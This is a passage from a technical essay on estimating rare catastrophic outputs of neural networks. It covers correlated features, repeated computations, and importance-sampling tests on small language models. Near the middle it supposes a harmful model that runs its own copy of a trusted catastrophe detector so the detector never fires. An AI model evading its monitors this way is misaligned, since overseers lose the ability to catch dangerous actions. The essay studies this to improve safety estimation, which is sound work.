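| 4 | $10^{-8}$ | $1.01 \times 10^{-6}$ | 101 |
| 10 | $10^{-20}$ | $10^{-6}$ | $10^{14}$ |
| 20 | $10^{-40}$ | $10^{-6}$ | $10^{34}$ |

Tracking covariances doesn't solve the problem. If an estimator used the exact values of all 190 covariances and set every higher-order cumulant to zero, the partition formula would raise its estimate from $10^{-40}$ to only about $5 \times 10^{-40}$. The missing probability comes from the cumulants that involve many features at once.

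This weak correlation, which all 20 features share, distorts the estimate far more than even the strongest possible correlation between two of them would. If two features were always active together and everything else were independent, the true probability would be $10^{-38}$, only a hundred times the estimate.

Sampling is also unlikely to reveal the correlation, because all of it comes from one input in a million. A hundred thousand runs would measure each feature's rate to within about 3%, but there is a 90% chance that none would trigger the common cause. An analyst who keeps sampling until the common cause turns up will also have seen the catastrophe, so the estimate will not have saved any runs.

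### What the rates alone can certify

Someone who knows only the 20 separate rates, and assumes nothing about how the features are related, can still prove something about the joint probability. It can't exceed the smallest of the rates, and it can't be so small that the rates no longer fit together. For events with probabilities $p_1, \ldots, p_{20}$,

$$\max\big(0,\; p_1 + \cdots + p_{20} - 19\big) \;\leq\; \Pr(\text{all 20}) \;\leq\; \min(p_1, \ldots, p_{20}).$$

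These are the Fréchet bounds. When every rate is 1%, they are 0 and 1%. The probability can be 1%, if the same inputs activate all 20 features, or 0, if no two features are ever active together, so the separate rates alone cannot narrow the range. Knowing exactly how often each pair is active together would lower the upper bound to about 0.01%, which is still $10^{36}$ times the independent estimate.

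The estimate of $10^{-40}$ lies almost at the bottom of this range, so nearly all the possible values of the true probability are above it. If any one of the 20 features is enough to cause a catastrophe, independence instead gives $1 - 0.99^{20} = 18.2\%$, and the bounds are 1% and 20%. That estimate could be 18 times too high but no more than about 10% too low. An overlooked correlation is therefore most dangerous when the catastrophe requires many unusual things to happen together.

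A missed correlation can also make a safe model look dangerous. Suppose a model does harm when one feature is active and a second feature, a safety check, is not. The first is active on 1% of inputs and the second on 2%, so assuming independence gives a probability of harm of $0.01 \times 0.98$, or nearly 1%. But if the safety check is active whenever the first feature is, the true probability is zero.

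### Redundant pumps

Nuclear engineers have long had to deal with this arithmetic, because plants rely on spare pumps, valves and generators. The simplest correction is the beta-factor model. It assumes that a fraction $\beta$ of each component's failures come from a shared cause that disables the whole group, and that the rest are independent. If each of $n$ components fails with probability $Q$, then

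$$\Pr(\text{all } n \text{ fail}) \approx \beta Q + \big((1-\beta)Q\big)^n.$$

Adding components makes the second term tiny but leaves the first unchanged. In the example of the 20 features, $\beta$ is $10^{-6}/10^{-2}$, or 0.0001.

Real equipment has larger values. *CCF Parameter Estimations, 2020 Update* (Ma and Kvarfordt, 2022) uses records from US nuclear plants to estimate how often components fail together. Its model is more detailed, with a separate factor for each number of components that fail at once. The general values, from 1997 to 2015, are about 0.02 for both components in a group of two and 0.005 for all three in a group of three. Suppose a pump fails to start once in a thousand attempts. If failures were independent, the probability of three pumps failing together would be one in a billion, but with $\beta = 0.005$ it is 5 in a million, 5,000 times higher. A fourth pump would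 divide the independent estimate by another thousand, but the general value for four components failing together is 0.0025, which suggests that in practice a fourth pump only halves the risk.

Engineers also use a different default from the presumption of independence. Only five US pressurised-water plants have two or more turbine-driven pumps in their auxiliary feedwater systems, which supply backup cooling water. From 2006 to 2020 those pumps had no common-cause failures, and no more than one independent failure of any given type. Because the pumps have almost no data of their own, Ma and Kvarfordt keep them at roughly the general values instead of concluding that they fail independently. A heuristic estimator would set $\beta$ to zero until someone pointed out a shared cause. Starting from a general value above zero would be safer, but the engineers' value comes from decades of recorded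 failures, and no comparable record exists for catastrophic features in neural networks.

### Sums of many terms

Correlations matter for sums as well as for products. A logit, or the score that a catastrophe detector compares with a threshold, adds up contributions from many units. Suppose a score is the sum of $n = 1{,}000$ terms, each with variance $\sigma^2$, and every pair of terms has correlation $\rho$. The variance of the sum is

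$$n\sigma^2\big(1 + (n-1)\rho\big).$$

With $\rho = 0.001$, the bracket is 1.999. Each correlation is tiny, but there are nearly half a million pairs, and together they double the variance. The average score doesn't change at all. If the score is Gaussian, the probability of exceeding a threshold changes as follows, with thresholds measured in the standard deviations that independence predicts:

| Threshold above the mean | If independent | With correlation 0.001 | Ratio |
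|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.16 | 0.24 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 0.023 | 0.079 | 3.5 |
| 4 | $3.2 \times 10^{-5}$ | $2.3 \times 10^{-3}$ | 74 |
| 6 | $9.9 \times 10^{-10}$ | $1.1 \times 10^{-5}$ | 11,000 |

The ratio grows quickly because the height of a bell curve $t$ standard deviations from its mean is proportional to $e^{-t^2/2}$. Doubling the variance halves the exponent. At $t = 6$, the exponent goes from $-18$ to $-9$, which alone multiplies the probability by $e^9$, or about 8,100. If the true variance is only 10% above the estimate, the probability of exceeding the six-standard-deviation threshold is still about five times the estimated one. If it is 1% above, the probability is about 20% higher.

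The size of the error depends heavily on the signs of the correlations. If half of the pairs, chosen at random, had a correlation of $-0.001$ instead, the contributions would mostly cancel. The variance would typically change by about 0.14%, and the tail probability by less than 3%. Random weights produce this kind of cancellation, which is one reason estimates work well on random networks. Training may not produce it, since training can push many units in the same direction whenever that improves the output.

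This error is at least easy to catch. A few hundred runs are enough to estimate the variance of the score to within about 10%, which would reveal that it is twice the prediction. This check would miss the common cause behind the 20 features, because it barely shows up in typical inputs.

### The shape of the tail

Even an exact mean and variance can give a bad tail estimate, because they say nothing about the shape of the distribution. The two-unit network that computes $|x|$ from a standard Gaussian $x$ is a simple example. The true probability that $|x|$ exceeds 4 is $6.3 \times 10^{-5}$. Each estimate below assumes that the output is Gaussian and uses the exact mean, 0.798, but they use different variances:

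| Source of the variance | Variance | Estimate of $\Pr(\lvert x\rvert > 4)$ |
|---|---|---|
| Independence | 0.682 | $5.3 \times 10^{-5}$ |
| Covariance propagation | 0.182 | $3 \times 10^{-14}$ |
| Exact | 0.363 | $5 \times 10^{-8}$ |

A Gaussian fitted to the output with the exact variance gives an estimate more than a thousand times too low. It falls off much too fast because its standard deviation is only 0.60, while the far tail of $|x|$ is two tails of a bell curve with standard deviation 1, folded together. Covariance propagation also underestimates the variance, so its estimate is about two billion times too low.

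The probability calculated with the incorrect variance from the independence assumption is within 17% of the truth only because two errors, a variance that is too large and a tail that is too thin, happen to cancel near a threshold of 4. The same calculation is 60% too high for the probability that $|x|$ exceeds 2, and too low by a factor of 13 for the probability that it exceeds 6. Testing an estimator at a single threshold could therefore make it look far better than it is.

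Including the third cumulant helps, but the threshold formula from cumulant propagation then gives $1.4 \times 10^{-6}$, which is still 45 times too low. Assuming a Gaussian shape can also make an estimate too high. A score spread evenly between $-1.73$ and $1.73$ has mean 0 and variance 1, so a Gaussian approximation gives it a probability of $3 \times 10^{-5}$ of exceeding 4, when the true probability is 0.

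Christiano and colleagues describe a physical system in which an approximation that works well for typical behaviour misses the cause of rare outcomes. Fifteen balls start at random positions on the left half of a frictionless pool table, each moving at one metre per second in a random direction. An estimator tracks the position and velocity of each ball separately and assumes the balls are independent. It predicts that after 20 seconds each ball is only slightly more likely to be on the left half than the right, and that this difference shrinks exponentially with time.

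But the balls might all start out moving almost exactly parallel to the line that divides the table in half. If they are far enough apart, they never collide, and all of them stay on the left. The chance that one ball is aligned closely enough to stay there for $t$ seconds is roughly proportional to $1/t$, so for 15 balls it is proportional to $1/t^{15}$. This probability is tiny, but it shrinks more slowly than any decaying exponential, so after long enough, these parallel starts account for most of the excess on the left. The estimator misses them because it assumes every pair of balls has a fresh chance to collide at each moment, even though balls on parallel paths never will.

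### Small errors that multiply

A third way to get a badly wrong answer is to make many modest errors in the same direction. Logical formulas show this clearly because the right answer is sometimes easy to calculate. In a 3-CNF formula, like the random ones described earlier, each clause joins three literals (variables or their negations) with "or", and every clause must hold. A clause fails only when all three of its literals are false, so an estimate that presumes independence multiplies by $7/8$ for each clause.

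Suppose one variable appears without negation in 20 clauses, and the other literals in those clauses all use different variables. If the shared variable is true, all 20 clauses hold. If it is false, each clause still has two chances to hold, and does so with probability $3/4$. The true probability is therefore

$$\frac12\left(1 + \left(\frac34\right)^{20}\right) \approx 0.50,$$

compared with $(7/8)^{20} \approx 0.069$ under independence. The estimate is about 7 times too low, which might be tolerable. But if there are ten such variables, each with its own 20 clauses, the errors multiply. The true probability is about $10^{-3}$, and the independent estimate is $2.5 \times 10^{-12}$, too low by a factor of about $4 \times 10^8$.

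In this example, considering the two values of each shared variable separately gives the exact answer. This is harder when lopsided variables share clauses with one another. The Alignment Research Center discusses two approximate corrections. The first uses the number $m$ of the $n$ variables that are true. If positive literals are more common than negative ones across the whole formula, an assignment with many true variables tends to satisfy many clauses at once. So the method fixes $m$, treats the clauses as independent given $m$, and averages over its possible values.

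This requires the probability that a clause holds when exactly $m$ variables are true. The clause "$x_1$ or not $x_3$ or $x_4$" fails only if $x_1$ and $x_4$ are false and $x_3$ is true, so it holds with probability

$$1 - \frac{\binom{n-3}{m-1}}{\binom{n}{m}} \;\approx\; 1 - \frac{m}{n}\left(1 - \frac{m}{n}\right)^2.$$

The binomial coefficient $\binom{n}{m}$ counts the ways to choose which $m$ variables are true. For this step, the Alignment Research Center's post mistakenly gives $\binom{n-3}{m-2}/\binom{n}{m}$, which is the probability that all three literals hold. It would be correct if "and" joined the literals. When half the variables are true, the formula gives about $1/8$ instead of $7/8$.

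The correction can be large. For 200 clauses on 100 variables with no negations, the independent estimate is again $(7/8)^{200}$, or $2.5 \times 10^{-12}$. But if 60 variables are true, each clause fails only about 6% of the time, and the chance that all 200 hold is about $3 \times 10^{-6}$. Nearly 3% of assignments have at least 60 true variables, and the chance that all the clauses hold rises steeply as more variables are true. Averaging over every possible number of true variables gives an estimate of about $2 \times 10^{-6}$, roughly 800,000 times the independent one.

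This method detects an overall tilt towards positive or negative literals, but it can miss a single very lopsided variable in an otherwise balanced formula. The second method estimates the effect of each variable separately and combines the results by linear regression. Its squared error is lower when averaged over random formulas, but it can return a probability below 0 or above 1. Neither method can be accurate for every formula, because the problem is almost certainly intractable in general.

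Links between clauses can also make the independent estimate too high. The Alignment Research Center gives a formula with three clauses on five variables:

$$(x_1 \text{ or not } x_3 \text{ or } x_4), \quad (\text{not } x_2 \text{ or } x_3 \text{ or not } x_5), \quad (x_2 \text{ or not } x_4 \text{ or } x_5).$$

Each clause fails on 4 of the 32 possible assignments. Any two clauses share a variable that appears with opposite signs, so no assignment makes both fail. That leaves $32 - 12 = 20$ satisfying assignments, a probability of $5/8 = 0.625$. Assuming the clauses are independent gives $(7/8)^3 \approx 0.670$, which is too high because some of the failures would overlap under independence.

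### Estimates and proofs

A formal proof would remove the danger of an overlooked correlation, but it has to hold however the parts of the network interact. The compact-proofs method tries to make such proofs short enough to be practical. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes how a program called a verifier takes a network's weights and an explanation of how the network works, and returns a worst-case lower bound on the network's accuracy. A better explanation gives a tighter bound and a proof that needs less computation.

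Jason Gross, Rajashree Agrawal, Lawrence Chan and others tried this in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024). They used one-layer transformers without MLPs, trained to output the largest number in a short list. Checking every possible input gives the tightest bound on accuracy but takes the most computation, while the trivial bound of 0% takes none. The researchers built proofs between these extremes, using different amounts of knowledge about how the network worked. More understanding led to shorter proofs, but shorter proofs gave looser bounds.

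The main obstacle was "compounding structureless errors". A network contains many small interactions that play no part in how it solves the task. Suppose a proof has to cover 1,000 of these, each of which could shift the output by up to 1 in either direction. Without a detailed analysis of them, the proof has to allow for a total shift of 1,000. If each one shifts the output by exactly 1 in a random direction, the total is typically only about 32. A heuristic estimator treats the shifts as unrelated and gives an estimate of about that size, which is far closer to the truth than the proof's bound unless the shifts happen to line up.

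The Alignment Research Center's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* argues that this problem rules out proofs as a long-term goal for large networks. Its example is an image-recognition network in which one neuron detects curves and passes the result to a later curve detector. A proof about the later neuron would have to show that no third neuron cancels the signal. Researchers who study such circuits assume that there is no such neuron until someone finds one. In general, proving that a system has no hidden structure is extremely hard. Nobody has proved that each digit makes up a tenth of the decimal expansion of π, although there is no known reason to expect otherwise. Christiano and colleagues give another example. A very large pool table might in principle support lifelike, self-replicating patterns of balls, so a proof that the independence estimate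 is accurate would have to show that such patterns are rare.

The Alignment Research Center also made a heuristic estimate for the list-maximum network. It roughly follows one of the proofs but approximates the error terms instead of bounding them, and it comes much closer to the network's true accuracy than the proved bounds do. This is good evidence that assuming the small errors are unrelated works for an average, but much weaker evidence about rare failures. Accuracy is an average over all inputs, so a common cause that acts on one input in a million could change it by at most one part in a million.

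The proved bounds don't settle the question of rare failures either. A proof that a network is at least 99.9% accurate still allows it to fail once in a thousand inputs. To certify a failure rate below $10^{-9}$, a proof could allow at most $10^{-9}$ in total for error from all the interactions it hadn't examined. "Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability" suggests replacing worst-case bounds with heuristic estimates of typical errors. The Alignment Research Center hopes to make such estimates reliable by searching a network thoroughly for structure, including links that arise when different layers repeat the same computation. In the example of the 20 features, the search would have to find the common cause itself, because the features' rates and covariances give almost no sign of it.

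## Repeated computations and consistency checks that layer-by-layer estimates miss

When a network computes the same quantity twice, the two results always agree, but an estimator that works through the network one layer at a time can miss this. The Alignment Research Center's 2024 post on tail risk describes a general approach in which such estimators replace the calculated distribution after each layer with a close match from a manageable family, such as the joint Gaussians used in covariance propagation.

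The post uses this framework because it is easy to explain, but calls it "fundamentally flawed". Each replacement discards information about how the network computed a value. Modelling every layer at once would keep that information, but a probability distribution over all the activations has other problems.

### A function computed twice

Thomas Read, one of the researchers behind the post, supplied an example of the lost information. Let $h$ be a pseudorandom function, meaning a program that outputs 1 on half of all inputs and 0 on the rest, in a pattern that no efficient test can tell from coin flips. The network has two stages:

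$$x \mapsto (x, h(x)), \qquad (x, y) \mapsto \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } h(x) = y \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The first stage passes on $x$ and $h(x)$. The second stage computes $h(x)$ again and checks it against the value it received. The two always match, so the network always outputs 1.

After the first stage, a layer-by-layer estimator has to describe the pair $(x, y)$. Since $y$ is 1 half the time and has no link to $x$ that the estimator can use, the estimator models $y$ as an independent fair coin flip. The second stage computes $h(x)$ again, and the estimator treats the result as another independent flip. Two such flips match with probability $1/2$, so the estimate is 0.5, while the true probability is 1.

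With $k$ unrelated functions $h_1, \ldots, h_k$, the network can run $k$ such checks. The size and direction of the error then depend on what the output reports:

| The network outputs 1 when | Estimate | Estimate for $k = 30$ | Truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| all checks agree | $2^{-k}$ | $9 \times 10^{-10}$ | 1 |
| at least one check disagrees | $1 - 2^{-k}$ | 0.999999999 | 0 |
| all checks disagree | $2^{-k}$ | $9 \times 10^{-10}$ | 0 |

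If an output of 1 is an alarm, the last two rows describe dangers that cannot occur. A single run of the network would cast serious doubt on the estimate in either of the first two rows. The false danger in the last row is harder to dismiss by testing, because its estimated probability is so small that ruling it out takes billions of runs.

Testing can also fail to reveal an underestimate if the checks matter only after a rare trigger. Suppose a model does something catastrophic when a one-in-a-billion condition holds and 30 such checks all agree. The checks always agree, so the true probability is $10^{-9}$, but the estimate is about $10^{-18}$. A million test runs would almost certainly not reveal the error.

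### Why extra computation does not help

Some kinds of repetition are easy to handle by tracking covariances. Kuang and Lin (2026), in *Exact Gaussian Moment Matching for Residual Networks*, consider $m$ units that all copy one standard Gaussian input, and an output that averages them. Treating the copies as independent gives the output a variance of $1/m$, but the true variance is 1. Tracking covariances gives the correct value because it accounts for the perfect correlation between the copies.

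Covariances don't help with Read's network, and neither do higher-order statistics. Suppose $x$ has 100 random bits, and write the bits and $h(x)$ as $+1$ or $-1$. An estimator could store the correlation of $h(x)$ with each input bit, each product of two bits, and so on. The squares of these correlations over all $2^{100}$ possible products add up to exactly 1. A random function spreads that total almost evenly, so the 166,751 products of at most three bits account for only about $10^{-25}$ of it. A pseudorandom function must have similar correlations with these products, since otherwise they could be used to distinguish it from a random function. Storing the whole relationship between $x$ and $h(x)$ would take a table with $2^{100}$ entries.

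Yet sampling gives the right answer immediately, because every run returns 1. A deductive estimator can get it too, by using the fact that both stages run the same program. It can then treat $h(x)$ as a single coin flip that appears twice. The two values match whichever way the coin lands, so the estimate is 1. This takes almost no computation, but it requires information about how $y$ was computed, which the layer-by-layer estimator discards after the first stage.

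The Alignment Research Center (ARC) traces the failure to an unstated assumption that approximation errors at different layers are uncorrelated. If two layers handle information in the same way, their errors can be correlated. In a later overview, ARC calls for a way to divide a model into simple pieces that cannot coordinate with one another. Dividing a network into layers may give simple pieces, but two layers that both compute $h(x)$ are perfectly coordinated.

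### Distributions over all the activations at once

The natural remedy is to model all the layers together, so that the description includes both copies of $h(x)$ and the link between them. Eric Neyman, another of the researchers, found a dilemma with this approach. Each input to a network produces one complete set of activations, covering every unit in every layer. Most imaginable sets are impossible, because no input produces them. A distribution over complete sets either gives some probability to impossible ones or gives them none.

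If a layer-by-layer estimate gives some probability to impossible combinations of activations, a network that checks its own consistency will turn that probability into a wrong answer. Kuang and Lin built a small counterexample to their own method, which models each layer as a Gaussian. A hidden unit outputs 2 if a standard Gaussian input is positive and 0 otherwise, so its mean and variance are both 1. The next unit fires only if that output exceeds 3, which never happens. But a Gaussian with mean 1 and variance 1 exceeds 3 about 2.3% of the time, so the method predicts that the unit sometimes fires. Multiplying that unit's output by a large enough weight makes the error arbitrarily large.

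Suppose instead that the distribution includes only sets of activations that some input can produce. It then corresponds to a distribution over inputs, though perhaps a different one from $D$, and the estimated probability of catastrophe is exactly right for that input distribution. The estimate can therefore be above zero only if the distribution includes an input that causes a catastrophe, and estimating from the weights was meant to avoid having to find such an input.

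Neyman's example makes the cost precise. Someone draws a function $f$ on $N$ inputs at random. Half the time $f$ is 0 everywhere, and half the time it equals 1 on a single hidden input. No efficient method can tell which kind it is. (The post suggests that a suitable distribution over 3-CNF formulas would behave like this.) For a random input, the probability that $f$ outputs 1 is either 0 or $1/N$, so the sensible estimate is

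$$\frac12 \times 0 + \frac12 \times \frac1N = \frac{1}{2N}.$$

An estimator restricted to possible activations can't give this answer. If $f$ is 0 everywhere, every input distribution gives an estimate of exactly 0. A positive estimate would therefore prove that $f$ has a hidden 1, which by assumption no efficient method can do reliably. So the estimator must nearly always return 0.

The difference between 0 and $1/(2N)$ is tiny for a single function, but it adds up across many. Suppose a network contains a million of these functions, drawn separately, each on the same $10^{18}$ inputs, and a catastrophe occurs if any of them outputs 1. About half of them have a hidden 1, so the true probability is almost certainly within 1% of $5 \times 10^{-13}$. Adding up the sensible estimates of $1/(2N)$ gives that figure. The restricted estimator still gives zero, because nobody can find any of the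 half million catastrophic inputs.

To answer $1/(2N)$, an estimator has to give some probability both to $f$ always being 0 and to $f$ having a hidden 1, although one of these is logically impossible for the function it was given. The estimator therefore has to give some probability to impossibilities. But a network might check for any particular impossibility, so the estimator can give each one almost no probability.

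### Summaries that match no distribution

The Alignment Research Center suggests keeping only some high-level properties of the distribution of activations, such as its moments (averages of products of activations), instead of modeling the full distribution. These properties would cover the whole network at once, and no real distribution would have to match them.

In Read's example, let $y$ and $y'$ be the two computed values of $h(x)$, and store $E[y] = E[y'] = E[yy'] = 1/2$. A bit equals its own square, so

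$$E[(y - y')^2] = \tfrac12 - 2 \times \tfrac12 + \tfrac12 = 0,$$

and the estimated probability of a failed check is zero. In Neyman's example, the summary can store $E[f] = 1/(2N)$ without specifying where the hidden 1 is. Someone still has to supply the value of $E[yy']$, which means noticing that the two computations are the same.

A footnote in the post gives the sum-of-squares method from optimisation as the model for such a procedure. For an even number $d$, the method assigns an average to every product of up to $d$ variables. The averages must add up correctly, and the average of $q^2$ must not be negative for any polynomial $q$ of degree at most $d/2$. Averages from a real distribution always satisfy these rules, but averages that don't come from any real distribution can satisfy them too.

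For instance, let $a$, $b$ and $c$ each be $+1$ or $-1$, with mean 0, and let each of the averages $E[ab]$, $E[bc]$ and $E[ca]$ be $-1/2$. These numbers satisfy all the rules for $d = 2$. They imply that

$$E[(a+b+c)^2] = 3 + 6 \times \left(-\tfrac12\right) = 0,$$

which no real distribution could produce, because the sum of three odd numbers is odd and its square is at least 1. The probability that all three are equal is the average of $(1 + ab + bc + ca)/4$, and here that comes to $-1/8$.

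Negative probabilities like this can arise because the averages no longer have to come from a real distribution. Raising $d$ to 4 removes this one, because the expression for the probability equals its own square, and the rules now require squares of degree-two polynomials to have nonnegative averages. But with $n$ variables, the number of averages grows roughly as $n^d$. If $d$ is large enough to rule out every impossible assignment, the averages come from a real distribution again, which brings back the problem with $1/(2N)$.

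A moderate $d$ is enough for Read's network if the summary includes every intermediate value in both computations of $h(x)$. Suppose both computations use the same gates in the same order. With $d = 4$, if the inputs to two matching AND gates have an average squared difference of zero, the rules imply that their outputs do too. Repeating this step for each pair of gates shows that $y$ and $y'$ also have an average squared difference of zero. If the second stage computed the same value with different gates, there would be no matching pairs to which this argument could apply, and a low $d$ might not be enough.

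Sum-of-squares is also designed for proving bounds, so it finds the most extreme answer the rules permit. An estimator instead needs a best guess within the permitted range, and the post gives no method for choosing one.

Wu notes that when cumulant propagation tracks orders above the second, it can no longer be neatly interpreted as replacing each layer's distribution with one from a simpler family. The statistics it tracks may not fit any distribution, which is why it sometimes gives negative probabilities. But it still doesn't record how earlier layers produced their values, so it would give about 0.5 for Read's network.

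### Shared weights in recurrent networks

Read's network is artificial, but real networks also reuse their parts. A recurrent network reads a sequence one item at a time, and at each step it applies the same weights to the new item and to the state carried over from the previous step. *Scaling Limits of Wide Neural Networks with Weight Sharing* (2019) treats a simple recurrent network as almost the same as an ordinary layered network with its weights shared across time steps. This sharing makes the steps related in a way that layers with separate weights are not, although the network isn't recomputing one value, since the state usually changes from step to step.

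The theorems about cumulant propagation assume independent weights, so they don't cover this case. Wu and colleagues list dependent weights as an open problem. The related theory that averages over random weights also relies on independence, which allows the calculation for a deep network to split into one factor per layer (*Lecture notes*, 2026).

*Unified field theoretical approach to deep and recurrent neuronal networks* (2021) finds that sharing weights makes a recurrent network's activity correlated across time steps, whereas layers with separate weights become correlated only through shared biases (constants added at each layer). The correlations across time steps vanish only when the activation function is symmetric about the origin (ReLU isn't), the network receives input only at the first step, and no biases are correlated over time.

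*Dynamical Isometry and a Mean Field Theory of RNNs* (2018) tested a theory that assumes separate weights at every step. The networks received an image of a handwritten digit, followed by 10 to 1,000 steps of random input, and then had to identify the digit. The theory closely predicted the longest sequence on which training still worked when the weights were separate, but with shared weights the results deviated from the prediction, although the overall pattern held. *Dynamical Isometry and a Mean Field Theory of LSTMs and GRUs* (2019) also reports deviations in two more complex recurrent designs.

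The effect can also disappear in very wide networks. *The Recurrent Neural Tangent Kernel* (2020) proves that, in the limit of infinite width, recurrent networks with shared and separate weights have the same kernel (a function that describes how training changes the network's predictions) when all inputs have the same length. All these results concern typical behaviour averaged over random weights, so we can learn little from them about the rare outputs of a single network.

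An estimator that reads the weights has one advantage. It multiplies by the actual matrix $W$ at every step, and that calculation is exact whether or not the network has used $W$ before. But the estimator can still go wrong because of what it leaves out. Take a wide network with no activation functions, whose weights have variance $1/n$ and whose second layer reuses the first layer's weights transposed, so that the network computes $W^{\top}Wx$. Mean propagation ignores covariances and gives each output a variance of about 1. The true variance is about 2, because $W^{\top}$ partly undoes $W$, so the output contains a copy of the original input plus noise. This error doesn't shrink as the network widens. If the second layer reused $W$ without transposing it, the estimate would be about right. Covariance propagation is exact in both cases.

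Whether reusing weights makes an estimate less accurate therefore depends on how the network reuses them and what the estimator tracks. Training algorithms use transposed weights to calculate how each weight should change. *Tensor Programs III* (2020) gives a condition under which the transposed weights can provably be treated as independent of the originals in that calculation. No comparable condition exists for estimating the tail probabilities of trained recurrent networks.

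Small trained recurrent networks have proved difficult. *AlgZoo*, a collection of tiny models from the Alignment Research Center, includes one that finds the position of the second-largest of ten numbers. It has 432 parameters, 256 of them in the matrix it reuses at each step. The researchers would regard a mechanistic estimate that matched random sampling on this model as "a major research breakthrough". The network is also narrow and trained, so weight sharing may not be the main obstacle. However, Wu built a useful deductive estimator for the accuracy of another small recurrent network, which suggests that weight sharing doesn't rule out the approach.

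### Residual connections and detectors

Residual connections create a different kind of repetition. A layer with a residual connection adds its input to the result of its own calculation on that input, so the two parts of the sum are related. Kuang and Lin derive the covariance between them exactly for several activation functions, and report that earlier work mostly left such layers out. For a single unit that computes $x + \mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ from a standard Gaussian $x$, treating the two parts as independent gives a variance of $1 + 0.341 = 1.341$. Their covariance is 0.5, and the variance of a sum includes twice the covariance, so the true variance is 2.341.

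That correction handles a direct copy, but residual connections also make Read's example easier to build. Transformers use them throughout, so later layers can still use information from early ones. A late layer can repeat an early layer's calculation and compare the results, much as Read's second stage does. If the calculation is complicated enough, the covariance between the bypass and the layer's output won't reveal the repetition. This is an inference from the architecture, and it doesn't show how often trained transformers do this.

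The catastrophe detector is also likely to repeat work. The Alignment Research Center's default plan is to use a weaker, trusted AI system as the detector and give it more time than the model had. The detector would go through each part of a proposed action, question the model about it and look for inconsistencies in the answers. If it checks an engineering plan thoroughly, it will probably redo some of the model's calculations. An estimator that treats the two sets of calculations as unrelated will then predict disagreements that never happen. The post does not measure how large this error would be.

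The same mistake could occasionally be useful. Suppose a harmful model runs its own copy of the detector and takes only actions that the detector will pass. The detector never fires, so the true tail probability is zero, although the model is dangerous. An estimator that overlooked the shared computation would wrongly predict that the detector sometimes catches these actions, which would be a better warning of the danger than the correct estimate of zero.

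## Tests on small language models against importance sampling

Read's network was built to defeat an estimator, so it is weak evidence of how well these ideas work on ordinary trained models. In 2024 Wu and Hilton tested them on three small language models, comparing two methods that use importance sampling to search for a rare output with two that extrapolate from the model's activations on ordinary inputs. All four methods run the model tens of thousands of times, so none estimates from the weights alone, but one relies directly on the presumption of independence.

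### The task

The rare event is deliberately simple. The model reads a short random text, and the event occurs if one particular token $t$ gets the highest logit for the next position. The model always picks the top-scoring token, so all the randomness is in the input, and the tail probability is

$$\Pr_{x \sim D}\big[M_t(x) > M_i(x) \text{ for every other token } i\big],$$

where $M_i(x)$ is the logit of token $i$.

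The models are transformers with one, two and four layers, trained on web text and computer code. They have a vocabulary of 48,262 tokens and represent each position by 512 activations. Each input has 21 to 34 tokens and comes from one of eight distributions. Some distributions imitate Python code, English, Spanish or strings of hexadecimal digits. In another, the texts begin with "He screamed:" or "She screamed:" and continue in random capitals and punctuation. The random tokens in every distribution are independent, so most texts are gibberish. Wu and Hilton developed their methods on four distributions and kept the other four for a final test, which gave similar results.

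To find the true probabilities, the researchers ran each model on $2^{32}$ (about 4.3 billion) inputs from each distribution and counted how often each token was the model's top-ranked output. They then picked 256 target tokens at random from those with probabilities between $10^{-9}$ and $10^{-5}$. On the hexadecimal inputs, the two larger models had fewer than 256 such tokens, so the researchers used all of them. At the bottom of this range, the measured probability is based on about four occurrences and has a standard error of roughly 50%.

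Each method could then use about $2^{16}$ (65,536) runs per target. In that many Monte Carlo samples, a token of probability $10^{-5}$ would appear less than once on average, and most of the targets are much rarer.

Wu and Hilton scored an estimate $q$ of a true probability $p$ by the Itakura–Saito loss,

$$\frac{p}{q} - \ln\frac{p}{q} - 1,$$

which is zero when the estimate is exact. It depends only on the ratio of the two numbers, so a factor-of-ten error counts the same at $10^{-9}$ as at $10^{-5}$. Underestimates cost more: an estimate ten times too low scores 6.7, and one ten times too high scores 1.4. An estimate of zero has an infinite loss. Because the methods often return zero, Wu and Hilton first transformed each method's outputs by a formula $ax^c + b$, choosing the three constants to minimise the loss.

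### Searching for the rare token

Independent Token Gradient Importance Sampling (ITGIS) makes helpful tokens more common at each position. It judges helpfulness by the gradient of the target logit, which predicts how much the logit would change if a given token stood at a given position. If $s_i(x_i)$ is the average gradient for token $x_i$ at position $i$, the new distribution is

$$q_i(x_i) \propto p_i(x_i)\, e^{s_i(x_i)/T},$$

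where $p_i$ is the original distribution and the temperature $T$ sets the strength of the push. Suppose a token normally appears at some position 1% of the time, and its score is $3T$ higher than every other token's. Under the new distribution it appears 17% of the time, and each input that contains it there counts about a seventeenth as much.

The gradients have to be averaged over the new distribution, which itself depends on them, so the algorithm works in rounds:

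1. Draw 256 inputs from the current distribution, starting with $D$.
2. Run the model on them and compute the gradients.
3. Update the scores with a moving average that favours recent rounds, and form the next distribution.

ITGIS averages the importance-sampling estimates from all 256 rounds. It keeps the positions independent, so it can't target combinations of tokens. For example, if the target logit is high only when the last two tokens match, adjusting the two positions separately can't capture that condition well.

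Metropolis–Hastings Importance Sampling (MHIS) handles combinations by scoring the whole input:

$$q(x) \propto p(x)\, e^{M_t(x)/T}.$$

Nobody can sample from this distribution directly, because normalising it would require a sum over every possible input. MHIS instead takes a random walk through the inputs, changing at most one token at a time:

1. Pick a random position in the current text.
2. Use the gradient there to score every possible replacement.
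3. Draw a replacement, favouring tokens that are common under $D$ and have high scores.
4. Accept or reject the change, with a probability chosen so that in the long run the walk visits each input in proportion to $q(x)$.

The idea for the replacement step came from Greedy Coordinate Gradient, an algorithm for finding prompts that defeat a model's safety training. MHIS runs 32 walks in parallel for 3,072 steps each. It discards the first 1,024 steps, when the walks may still depend on their starting points, and uses the rest to estimate the tail probability and the missing normalising constant.

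### Extrapolating from ordinary activations

Gaussian Logit Difference (GLD) is a simple baseline. It subtracts the highest logit from the target's logit on each sampled input, fits a Gaussian to these gaps, and uses it to estimate the probability of a gap of zero or more. For example, if the gaps have a mean of $-10$ and a standard deviation of 2, zero is five standard deviations above the mean and the estimate is $2.9 \times 10^{-7}$. The gap can never be positive, so a Gaussian is the wrong shape near zero. Wu and Hilton instead used a similar formula with adjustable constants, which they fitted to the true probabilities.

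Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD) applies the presumption of independence to the model's last list of 512 activations, which the model multiplies by a matrix to get the logits. It works as follows:

1. Run the model on $n = 65{,}536$ inputs from $D$ and record the final activations each time.
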